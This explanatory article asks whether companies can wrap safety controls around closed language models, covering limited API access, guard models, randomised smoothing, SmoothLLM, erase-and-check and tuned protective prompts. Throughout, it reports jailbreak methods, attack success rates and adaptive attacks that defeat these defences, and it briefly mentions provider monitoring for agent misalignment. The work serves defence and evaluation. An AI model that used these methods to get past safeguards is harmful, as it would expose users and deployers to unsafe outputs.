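# Can outsiders build safety controls for AI models they cannot inspect?

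## What an outsider can see and change

Many companies build products on large language models that they neither own nor can inspect. A language model takes in text and produces more text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an API, a network interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. A model that outsiders can reach only this way is a *closed model*, while an open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and examine. The developer that serves a closed model is the *provider*, and a company that builds a product on it is a *deployer*. The deployer is responsible for what its product does, but it can only add safety controls around the model. Such a control,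 called a *wrapper*, acts on the model's input, its output, or the actions that the output triggers, without changing the model.

An online pharmacy might run a chat assistant on a closed model. The assistant answers questions about medicines, looks up orders and can place repeat orders. It must never tell a customer that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. Most people whose questions could lead to such an answer will ask them innocently. A few will try a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The assistant also reads product reviews and web pages, any of which could contain a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads that it then follows against its user's wishes.

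### One request, there and back

A customer asks whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets. Her message first reaches the pharmacy's own server, where the pharmacy can read it and the earlier conversation. The pharmacy's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and may run a first check on the message. It then sends the message, the earlier conversation and the system prompt to the provider.

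The pharmacy can't see much of what happens next. The provider may run its own filters. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that several Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. The pharmacy then gets a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", but it can't see the classifier or its threshold. A refusal can also arrive halfway through an answer. Anthropic advises discarding the partial text, which is awkward if the pharmacy has been showing it to the customer word by word.

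A deployer can ask for a second model to answer whenever the first declines. By default, Anthropic picks the second model based on the category of the refusal. It does not publish the routing for each model, but the response names the model that answered. Once a conversation has switched, later turns can go straight to the second model for about an hour. So the pharmacy may have tested its wrapper on one model and have another answer the customer.

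OpenAI also monitors for misalignment during agent work. According to its *Changelog* (2026), this monitoring came with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review.

The pharmacy has only *black-box access* to the model, which means it can see the inputs and outputs but not the *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. It therefore cannot train a *probe* on this model, a small classifier that uses activations to detect some property, such as whether the model represents a request as harmful. Training one requires *white-box access*, meaning access to the model's weights and internal states.

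Nor does it get the model's full reasoning. Current models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and a safety team would like to read it, since it might show that the model had noticed a drug interaction and then left it out. As of early December 2026, the pharmacy cannot have it from any of the three providers:

- OpenAI, in a guide to reasoning that covers GPT-6.2 Astra, offers a count of the hidden tokens (the pieces, often shorter than a word, in which models read and write) and, on request, a summary.
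- In Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the company rules out returning the raw text under any setting. On these models even the summary is off by default, and a different model writes it.
- Google offers optional summaries too, as Google's *Gemini thinking* sets out for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

A wrapper that checks one of these summaries is checking only a restatement of the model's reasoning. Asking the model to include its reasoning in its answer does not solve this at Anthropic, which may refuse such requests under a category specifically for them.

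Providers give the deployer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the deployer's software can pass back on the next turn but cannot read. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops this stored reasoning if the deployer has edited anything that came before it, including an earlier tool result. Suppose the pharmacy discovers on turn five that a web page from turn two contained a planted instruction. Its wrapper can remove the page from the record, but the model then loses the reasoning that came after it. Cleaning the page before the model first reads it avoids this loss.

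The model may need to look something up before it answers. It cannot query the pharmacy's interaction table or place an order by itself, so it returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to give it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that the deployer's application executes its own tools, and Anthropic's loop works the same way. The model pauses, the deployer's software runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model continues. The firm has its best view of the path here, because it sees each action in full before the action happens. The exception is a tool that the provider hosts. Since September 29, 2026, OpenAI has offered agents a browser that runs on OpenAI's machines, while the deployer's software handles website approvals and sign-in.

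Finally the answer comes back as text, the pharmacy runs whatever check it likes, and the customer reads the result.

### The vanishing log-probabilities

Some APIs return *log-probabilities* along with text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these APIs report the logarithm of that probability for the chosen token and a few likely alternatives. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a paper on the access that auditors need, Cen and Alur (2024) class this as "gray-box" access, which provides a little more information than black-box access.

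Log-probabilities are useful because they show how strongly the model favored its answer. Suppose the pharmacy asks a model whether a draft answer is safe to show, yes or no. The returned text is "yes" whether the model gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%. But the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" is about 0.04 in the first case, ln(0.51/0.49), and about 4.6 in the second, ln(0.99/0.01). The pharmacy can use this difference as a score and choose its own threshold, for example by sending every draft that scores below 3 to a pharmacist.

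Log-probabilities are now mostly unavailable on the strongest closed models. OpenAI announced at GPT-6 Astra's release that the model does not return them. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting them whenever reasoning is on. This implies that they remain available only on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which can run with reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra cannot run with reasoning off, so the rule would exclude it. Anthropic's Claude models do not return log-probabilities either, so *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) had to leave them out of its comparison of open and closed models.

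Google, by contrast, introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but seems to have since withdrawn them from some newer models. In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers said the feature worked one day and failed the next on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another customer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they could not get log-probabilities from either model but still got them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. These user reports do not establish whether Google intended the change as policy. Either way, a firm whose wrapper relied on log-probabilities would have had to rebuild it.

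Since June 4, 2026, OpenAI has let developers request moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer in the same response. A deployer can feed these scores into its own filter, but they come from a separate moderation model and don't measure the main model's confidence.

### Where a wrapper can act

The pharmacy can intervene at four points in the request path. It can block the *input*, rewrite it, or add protective instructions. It can withhold the *output* or replace it with a safe answer. It can ask the model the same question several times and *choose among the answers*. It can also control *actions* by refusing a tool call or never giving the model the tool. The usual control on inputs and outputs is a *guard model*, a separate and often much smaller model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI has offered a ready-made control for actions,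 which lets developers on its Agents API send supported tool requests to a model that approves or denies them.

For the simplest case, a filter on each side, the wrapped system is

output filter(model(input filter(*x*))),

or *g*(*M*(*f*(*x*))) for short, where *x* is the customer's message. The pharmacy designs *f* and *g*. It cannot touch *M*. And *M* is not the bare model, either: it is everything behind the API, including the provider's filters and any substitute model. With a choice among answers, *g* takes several outputs of *M* where it took one before. With tools, the system runs round the loop many times, and a check on actions sits between one pass and the next.

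*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, uses the word "guardrail" for much the same thing and sorts the methods by whether they act before, during or after the model's run. The pharmacy cannot use methods that read internal features during the run. The survey counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the resulting content is harmful. A jailbreak that gets past the input filter has still failed if the model refuses the request. A filter can therefore have a high miss rate even when few attacks succeed against the whole system, so the figure that matters to the pharmacy is the attack success rate for the whole system.

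An *auditor* judges a system without operating it. Cen and Alur distinguish three kinds: internal auditors, who belong to the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third parties, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. An auditor with an API account sees as much of the closed model as the pharmacy does. An auditor who can only use the pharmacy's chat window sees just the question and the final answer. When the assistant declines to answer, that auditor often cannot tell whether *f*, *g*, the provider's filter or the model caused the refusal.

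### Two ways to tune a wrapper

Filters and protective instructions need tuning to find the wording or threshold that works. The pharmacy can do this in two ways.

The firm can download an open model and use it as a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the closed one. It can run the surrogate on its own machines as often as it likes and compute gradients, which show how a small change to each adjustable number would raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. A program can use the gradients to improve the wrapper step by step. The firm then puts the finished wrapper around the closed model and hopes for *transfer*, which means that a result or a control carries over from the surrogate to the closed model. Transfer isn't guaranteed, because the two models were trained differently and an instruction that improves one model's behavior may do little for the other's. Chlenski and colleagues treat transfer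 as something to measure for each pair of models and each task, by testing how well a measurement on the surrogate predicts the same measurement on the closed model.

The alternative is to tune the wrapper on the closed model itself, by sending test prompts, scoring the answers, adjusting the wrapper and repeating. This avoids the question of transfer, but without gradients the search must rely on scores alone, and every step costs money. At the prices OpenAI published for GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a round of 10,000 test prompts with 500 tokens in and 2,500 out (the hidden reasoning counts as output) costs about $260. That is a small expense for a final check, but a search that needs 500 such rounds would cost $130,000.

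The provider's defences also hamper testing with harmful prompts. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. A tester's batch of harmful prompts can look just like such an attempt. Each refusal also hides what the model would have done if the filter had missed the prompt. A sensible firm would run the long search on the surrogate, then a last round of tests on the closed model.

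### What would count as working

A wrapper "reliably works" if it passes four tests, and a good result on one says little about the others.

The *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result, must be low on the closed model. A low rate on the surrogate is only a reason to expect a low rate on the closed model. The more often an attacker can try, the lower this rate must be. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

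The *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless requests that the wrapper blocks or flags, must be low enough for the business to accept. Suppose the pharmacy gets 10,000 questions a day and ten of them are attacks. A filter that catches nine of the ten, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will also stop about 100 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten of its alarms will be wrong. Many of those customers will have asked real questions about dangerous drugs, which a pharmacy should answer.

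The wrapper must also pass *adaptive testing*, in which the adversary knows about the control and adjusts to it. A filter that stops every attack on a published list may work only on those attacks. A real attacker can keep sending messages through the pharmacy's chat window, see which ones get past the filter, and revise the next one.

The wrapper also has to keep working when *M* changes, and *M* can change without any decision by the pharmacy. On September 25, 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed how two models already in service handled images and advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

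## Adding noise to inputs: the first wrappers with a proof

Even adaptive testing cannot rule out a better attack. An attacker can change the label that an image classifier assigns to a photograph by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Stronger attacks of this kind kept breaking defences that had passed earlier tests, so some researchers looked for a proof that no change below a certain size could alter the label.

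The method that scaled best is *randomised smoothing*. It needs only a classifier's answers, so an outsider can wrap it around a closed model. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers far smaller than today's language models. None of this work would protect the pharmacy's chat assistant, but it shows what a proof about a closed model requires and why the same kind of proof guarantees so little for text.

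### How a vote produces a guarantee

Suppose the pharmacy also uses a closed classifier to identify tablets from customers' photographs. For each photograph, a smoothing wrapper does three things:

1. It makes many copies and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
2. It sends all the copies to the classifier and counts the labels that come back.
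3. It returns the label with the most votes.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the winner stays the same as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is the *certified radius*. The distance an attacker has moved an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

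With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures, has 3,072 pixel values. An attacker could move an image a distance of 0.32 by changing one value by about a third of its range, or by changing every value by about 0.006, which is one or two steps on the usual 256-step scale. The guarantee covers both changes and any other change that moves the image the same distance.

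The proof needs only queries because it assumes the worst about the classifier. If the attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by *d*, and the old and new clouds overlap. Of all the classifiers that would give the winning label to 90% of the old cloud, the one that loses the most votes in the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Even there, the winning label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/σ), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. For pA = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and *d* = 0.32, that share is one half, so the winner keeps its majority after any shorter move. Every other classifier with the same pA does at least as well, so the pharmacy doesn't need the weights, only pA, which it can estimate by counting votes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the same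 result as a packing problem and shows that no method that uses only pA can guarantee more.

Counting only estimates pA, so the wrapper must use a cautious lower figure, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies that all get the same label support a pA of only 0.933, which caps the radius at about 0.37 when σ is 0.25. With 10,000 copies that all get the same label, the cap rises to about 0.80. A larger σ also raises the radius, but it makes the copies harder to recognise.

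The guarantee covers only the stability of a label, so the wrapped classifier may mistake one tablet for another and still have a large radius. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the wrapped classifier labels correctly with a radius at or above a chosen value.

### A denoiser trained on stand-ins

Ordinary classifiers do badly with this method. They weren't trained on heavily noisy images, so they mislabel the noisy copies, pA is low, and the radius shrinks to zero. A developer can fix this by retraining the classifier on noisy images, but an outsider can't.

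*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adds a second network, a denoiser, in front of the closed classifier. The wrapper adds noise to the input, the denoiser removes as much of it as it can, and the classifier labels the result. Earlier defences tried to remove the attacker's changes, and stronger attacks broke them. This denoiser's task is easier because it only has to remove noise that the wrapper itself added. The proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together.

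Salman and colleagues got better certificates by training the denoiser to make the classifier give the cleaned picture the same label as the original than by training it to restore the original picture. The cleaned pictures had strange artefacts and looked worse to a person, but the classifier labelled them more reliably. This training needs gradients from the classifier, so when the classifier was closed, they used gradients from surrogate models.

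They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and vote, no denoiser | 4% | 3% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates | 31% | 20% |
| Denoiser trained with white-box access | 33% | 41% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 52% | 45% |

Surrogates gave 27 of the 29 points that white-box access gave on ImageNet, but 17 of 38 on CIFAR-10. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. First, the ImageNet surrogates were smaller networks from the target's own family, while the fourteen CIFAR-10 surrogates came from many families. Second, the ImageNet denoisers learned to restore pictures first and used the classifier's labels only for fine-tuning, because full training took too much compute. The best white-box denoiser on CIFAR-10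 had learned from the target's labels from the start, so replacing the target with a surrogate could reduce its gain more. Using more surrogates helped denoisers trained that way, especially at high noise, but fine-tuned denoisers did about as well with one surrogate as with fourteen.

A poor surrogate weakens this wrapper but does not make its guarantee false. The surrogate shapes the denoiser, but the wrapper still counts votes from the real closed classifier and calculates the radius from that count. If the denoiser transfers badly, the votes split and the radius is small. The pharmacy would see this in each photograph's radius. If the provider replaced the model overnight, the next morning's votes and radii would come from the new model. A filter tuned on a surrogate and then installed has no such built-in check.

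Salman and colleagues also tried the method on four commercial services whose models they could not inspect: Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai. They took 100 ImageNet pictures, sent 100 noisy copies of each to every service, and computed the certificates from the top label returned for each copy. On all four services, adding a denoiser gave better certified accuracy than noise alone, and denoisers trained on surrogate models generally did best. On Azure, using 1,000 copies per picture instead of 100 raised certified accuracy. The sample is small, and the paper shows the results as curves without exact figures.

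### Doing without a stand-in

Sometimes an outsider has no sensible surrogate. Someone protecting a hospital's closed diagnostic system, for example, may not know which open model resembles it. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained the denoiser using only queries to the closed classifier.

Their method estimates the missing gradient by trial. It nudges the classifier's input a little in a random direction, sees how much the loss changes (the loss is the number that training tries to reduce), and repeats this for *q* directions:

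estimated gradient = (1/*q*) × the sum over all *q* nudges of (*d*/μ) × [loss after the nudge − loss before] × direction,

where μ is the size of the nudge and *d* is now the number of input values. Each nudge shows the slope in one direction and nothing about the rest. Multiplying by *d* makes up for the unseen directions on average, but it also magnifies the random error, so the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to *d*/*q*. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 192 nudges, *d*/*q* is 16. In this form the method worked badly. At a radius of 0.25 it reached a certified accuracy of 19.16%.

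The remedy was an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the list. Zhang and colleagues first trained one on plain images, which required no queries to the classifier. They then froze the decoder and treated it and the closed classifier as a single black box with 192 inputs instead of 3,072. With the same 192 queries, *d*/*q* fell to 1 and certified accuracy rose to 45.69%. With so few inputs, they could also nudge each one in turn, which removed the randomness and raised certified accuracy to 54.87%. White-box gradients gave 51.74% without an autoencoder and 59.12% with one.

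The 19.16% is a weak baseline, since it comes from the paper's own direct version of the query-only idea. The paper does not include a comparison with the surrogate method, for which Salman and colleagues had reported 45% on the same type of network at the same radius, though the two set-ups differ in other ways. On STL-10, whose pictures have nine times as many pixels, the autoencoder had to compress harder, and accuracy on unattacked pictures fell to 45.67%, compared with 53.36% for white-box denoised smoothing.

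The larger drawback is the number of queries. Training made 600 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, with 192 queries per picture on each pass, for a total of nearly 5.8 billion. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on their own hardware, where a query costs almost nothing, but an outsider charged a hundredth of a cent per query would pay about $576,000. The method also needs an output that shifts slightly with each nudge, such as the probability of each label, because a bare label would hardly ever change. Providers have been withdrawing this kind of output from their strongest language models. *DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later made such gradient estimates more efficient. It trained a whole small image classifier by queries alone to 86.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reported gains of 10–20% over earlier methods in applications that included certified defence.

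### From pixels to words

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount, the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. One can count changed characters or tokens, but neither count measures how much the meaning changed. "Never take these together" and "always take these together" differ by one word and give opposite advice, while two versions of the same dangerous request may share no words. Attackers who alter images also usually want their changes to go unnoticed. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chat assistant has no reason to hide changes from people, and can append a string of gibberish longer than the request.

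Researchers who applied the idea to text therefore had to choose which changes their proofs would cover. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) chose strings appended to a message. They had noticed that most of the machine-generated strings in one family of jailbreaks stop working after random changes to a tenth of the characters. Their wrapper makes *N* copies of the incoming message, randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. It judges whether each answer is harmful, takes a majority vote, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

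The proof assumes that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the appended string change. One can then compute α, the chance that a single copy gets a safe answer, from *k*, the length of the string and the percentage of characters altered. The binomial formula then gives the chance that the vote comes out safe. If α is 0.8, a vote among ten copies comes out safe about 99.4% of the time.

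This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. The proof for images holds for any classifier and any attack up to a given size. The proof for SmoothLLM assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack, but an attacker can write a jailbreak in ordinary sentences, which stay readable with a few letters wrong. In tests by Robey and colleagues, using more than six altered copies of the prompt cut the success rate of machine-generated attack strings from 98% to under 1% on the open model Vicuna, and from about half to under 1% on Llama 2. Against an attack in ordinary language, the wrapper cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on the closed model GPT-3.5, but only by half on GPT-4.

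Robey and colleagues also tried an attack tuned to a simplified version of their wrapper and found it no stronger than the original. That result did not hold when Chen, Wei and colleagues later optimised an attack through the complete defended system. On 50 harmful requests, between 32% and 38% of SmoothLLM's answers were no longer refusals. Their count is crude because they checked only for stock refusal phrases, so a confused answer counted as a success for the attacker. But they also warn that randomness hampers the attacker's search, so a failed search is poor evidence that no working attack exists.

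Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the brittleness assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the attack success rate fell smoothly and levelled off above zero, at about 1.3% on Llama 2 with scattered changes. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack survives *k* or more changes with probability at most ε. In their worked example, with *k* = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies per message are enough for a 95% guarantee.

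The paper estimates ε as an average over a set of known attacks, but the vote calculation treats it as the chance that each copy of one particular attack survives the noise. Suppose that one attack in twenty survives every time and the other nineteen never do. The average is still 5%, but all ten copies of the surviving attack get through, so the vote doesn't stop it. The threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the wrapper. The deployer therefore gets a forecast about attacks like those it has already collected.

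The wrapper is at least affordable. At the prices used earlier for GPT-6.1 Sol, ten copies of each message would raise the cost of 10,000 questions from $260 to $2,600. But answers get worse. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided most of this loss by using the noisy copies only for the vote and answering the original message if the vote came out safe.

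### Erasing tokens until the request appears

Kumar and colleagues get a proof without adding noise. Their wrapper, erase-and-check, surrounds a safety filter, such as a guard model, and leaves the model that answers unchanged. It runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the wrapper blocks the message.

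The proof takes one step. If an attacker disguises a harmful request by appending up to *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, and the filter flags it if it would flag that request alone. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on undisguised requests. On the harmful requests in the test, this rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the job. When set to handle additions of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts.

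The pharmacy could run this filter on its own machines, without a surrogate or any calls to the closed model. But if the filter wrongly blocked 3% of 10,000 harmless questions a day, it would turn away 300 customers. The pharmacy's error rate may be even higher, because harmless questions about medicine can look harmful when shortened. For example, removing the end of "Which of these tablets could kill my dog if she finds them?" leaves "Which of these tablets could kill".

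The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens anywhere other than the end of the message. For a message of 100 tokens and a limit of 20, defending against appended text takes 21 checks. Defending against one block inserted anywhere takes about 2,000, and against single tokens scattered through the message, more than 10²⁰, which no computer could finish. Kumar and colleagues also offer a version that checks a random 30% of the shortened messages. It caught over 90% of one kind of automated attack, but it has no proof.

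Even the full version covers only attacks that leave the original request intact somewhere in the message. If an attacker rewords the request, erasing parts of the message cannot recover the original.

### What a certificate for text is worth now

Chen, Wei and colleagues produced the most informative recent result on a closed language model. They used smoothing in its original form, which assumes nothing about how the attack behaves. With GPT-4o as a safety detector, they gave each token of a harmful request a 10% chance of random replacement and counted how often the detector still judged the result harmful. They certified the detector against changes to 2.02 tokens on average. When they altered characters instead, they certified it against changes to 3.84 characters. The automated attacks in the same paper append 20 tokens.

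Two settings made even this possible. The first is the number of noisy copies, one million per request. The other is the threshold. The smoothed detector flags a message if as few as 46 in a million of its noisy copies look harmful. A variant that blanks tokens out instead of replacing them has a simple formula that shows why the threshold has to be so low. If noise blanks each token with probability β, and the attacker has changed *d* tokens, only the copies in which all *d* happen to be blank are certain to look the same as before. They make up a share β^*d* of the total. The guaranteed share of harmful verdicts is therefore

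pA − (1 − β^*d*),

where pA is the share before the attack. With β = 0.1, even a perfect pA of 1 leaves a guarantee of 0.1 after one changed token, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A threshold of one half is out of reach from the first change. When Chen, Wei and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six test configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

A threshold this low risks false alarms. They chose it by checking harmless prompts from a general chat benchmark, and they say this does not measure the false-alarm rate in wider use. A pharmacy's customers routinely ask about overdoses and dangerous combinations, and a few random word changes could easily make 46 in a million copies of such a question look harmful.

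It also makes the detector expensive to run. After an attack that the certificate covers, only about 46 copies in a million may still look harmful, so the wrapper must check some 22,000 copies to raise one alarm on average. If the detector reads 100 tokens for each copy and answers with one, that costs about $4.60 per message at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, excluding any hidden reasoning. The million copies used for the published certificates would cost about $210 per message.

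Better mathematics would not help much with requests this short. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens one can change in each request before the harmful meaning disappears. The average was 2.12, so 2.02 is already close to the most that this kind of certificate could sensibly guarantee. The problem is that changing the same number of tokens can either disguise a request or turn it into a different one. The method does fall short on longer texts. When the team repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama 3 reached only 6.62, even with heavier noise.

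Other recent work requires access that API customers don't have. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides random tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, and fine-tunes the model to cope with the gaps. Both steps need the model's weights, and certification takes 100,000 samples. The proof also does not support the paper's recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens in each copy. Any one token is then hidden in only 30% of the copies, so the proof requires the winning verdict to lead by more than 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1.

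*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take both pictures and text, and studies how much of the certificate remains with fewer samples than the usual tens or hundreds of thousands per input. The certificate covers only changes to the picture, so if a customer sends the pharmacy a photograph of a tablet with a typed question, it would not cover changes to the question.

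## Protective instructions tuned on one model and used on another

The pharmacy can write a protective instruction, a short text meant to make harmful answers less likely, and have its server attach it to every request. The text can go in the system prompt, or before or after the customer's message. This is much cheaper than voting over noisy copies because it needs no extra calls and may add only a few dozen tokens.

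Anyone can write protective instructions by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also used programs to search for the best wording. The early search methods need gradients, so they run on an open model that stands in for the target, and they include no check that the resulting wording works on the target.

### Searching for the wording

To prepare for attackers who adapt, the program searches for attacks and for wording in turn. It tries to solve a min-max problem:

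min over *d* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *H*(*d*, *a*) ].

Here *d* is the instruction, *A* is the set of attacks considered, and *H*(*d*, *a*) is how often the model gives a harmful answer under attack *a* with instruction *d* in place. The inner search (the max) finds the attack that most often produces harmful answers under the current wording. The outer search (the min) changes the wording to make this worst-case rate as low as possible.

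A count of harmful answers gives a program no slope to follow. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, replaced it with two losses:

- *L*adv = −log(probability of a compliant answer)
- *L*safe = −log(probability of a refusal)

Each loss falls as its answer becomes more likely. A refusal with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The inner search picks the attack with the lowest *L*adv, and the outer search then lowers *L*safe under that attack.

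Zhou and colleagues ran this search on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. The instruction was a 20-token suffix. At each of 500 steps, the program used gradients to find possible replacement tokens, tried a batch of them, and kept the best. Every 50 steps, it reselected the most effective attack. The search took a few hours and produced a suffix that people cannot understand.

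The paper also offers guarantees for new requests and new attackers, but not for a new model. As printed, the bound for new attackers improves as the attacker gets stronger, which contradicts the paper's explanation of it.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, added a term for harmless questions. Their outer search minimises

α *L*benign + (1 − α) *L*safe,

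where *L*benign is the loss on a good answer to a harmless question and α sets how much usefulness counts. For closed targets, they tuned a single 15-token prefix on two open models at once, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, by adding up the losses from both.

### The first tests on closed models

Both teams then tried their wording on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives attack success rates without and with the instruction. JailbreakBench and HarmBench are public sets of 100 and 400 harmful requests. Mo and colleagues used requests from a third set, AdvBench.

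| Tuned on | Test | GPT-3.5 | With instruction | GPT-4 | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | JailbreakBench, ordinary-language attack | 76% | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| Llama 2 | JailbreakBench, machine-generated strings | 34% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | JailbreakBench, hand-written jailbreaks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | HarmBench, average of six attacks | 27.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
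| Two Vicunas | AdvBench, ordinary-language attack | 63% | 5% | 34% | 2% |
| Two Vicunas | AdvBench, machine-generated strings | 92% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Two Vicunas | AdvBench, average of five attacks | 42.2% | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0.8% |

Without a defense, three of the six attack success rates on JailbreakBench are 1% or lower, so no instruction could have lowered them by more than one percentage point. On GPT-4, the ordinary-language attack leaves the most room for improvement, and both instructions appear to work very well against it.

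Much simpler texts worked nearly as well as the tuned ones. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the tuned suffix with a few examples, the ordinary-language attack succeeded 10% of the time on GPT-4 and 8% on GPT-3.5. Out of 100 requests, the tuned suffix stopped four more on one model and two more on the other. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, a hand-written reminder to behave responsibly cut the same attack's success rate on GPT-4 to 4%. Compared with the reminder, their tuned prefix helped usefulness more than safety. GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell from 9.32 to 6.28 with the reminder and to 8.77 with the prefix.

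The Llama 2 suffix also reduced attack success far less on HarmBench, which includes categories, such as copyright, missing from the tuning requests. The ordinary-language attack succeeded on GPT-4 31.2% of the time, down from 33.8%, although it was one of the three attacks used in tuning. Attacks that use machine-generated strings account for nearly two-thirds of GPT-4's average improvement. Excluding those attacks, the average success rate falls only from 18.6% to 17.0%.

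The drop from 92% to 4% on GPT-3.5 has a different weakness. Mo and colleagues tuned the prefix against this kind of attack string on two Vicuna models and generated the test strings on the same two models, though a real attacker has no reason to use the defender's models.

Neither team tested a closed model against attackers who could adapt to the instruction. Mo and colleagues did run such a test on open models, where success rates rose from 0–5% to 9–37%. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, retested the Llama 2 suffix on Llama 2 itself. Attacks prepared without knowledge of the suffix succeeded 16.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% on the model without the suffix. A partly different set of attacks that could adapt to the suffix averaged 52.6%. Adapted machine-generated strings reached 92%, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported 0% in their own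 adaptive test of such strings. Xiong and colleagues' figures are rough, because they were promoting a rival method and counted successes by matching phrases, but a gap that large suggests that the suffix was fragile even on the model it was tuned on.

### The same words on newer models

Later methods can work without gradients. In *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a language model read the cases in which a protective instruction failed, criticised the wording and rewrote it. A second search improved the attacks in the same way, and the two searches alternated for eight rounds. The method only needs to send the model text and read its replies, so it can run directly on a closed model.

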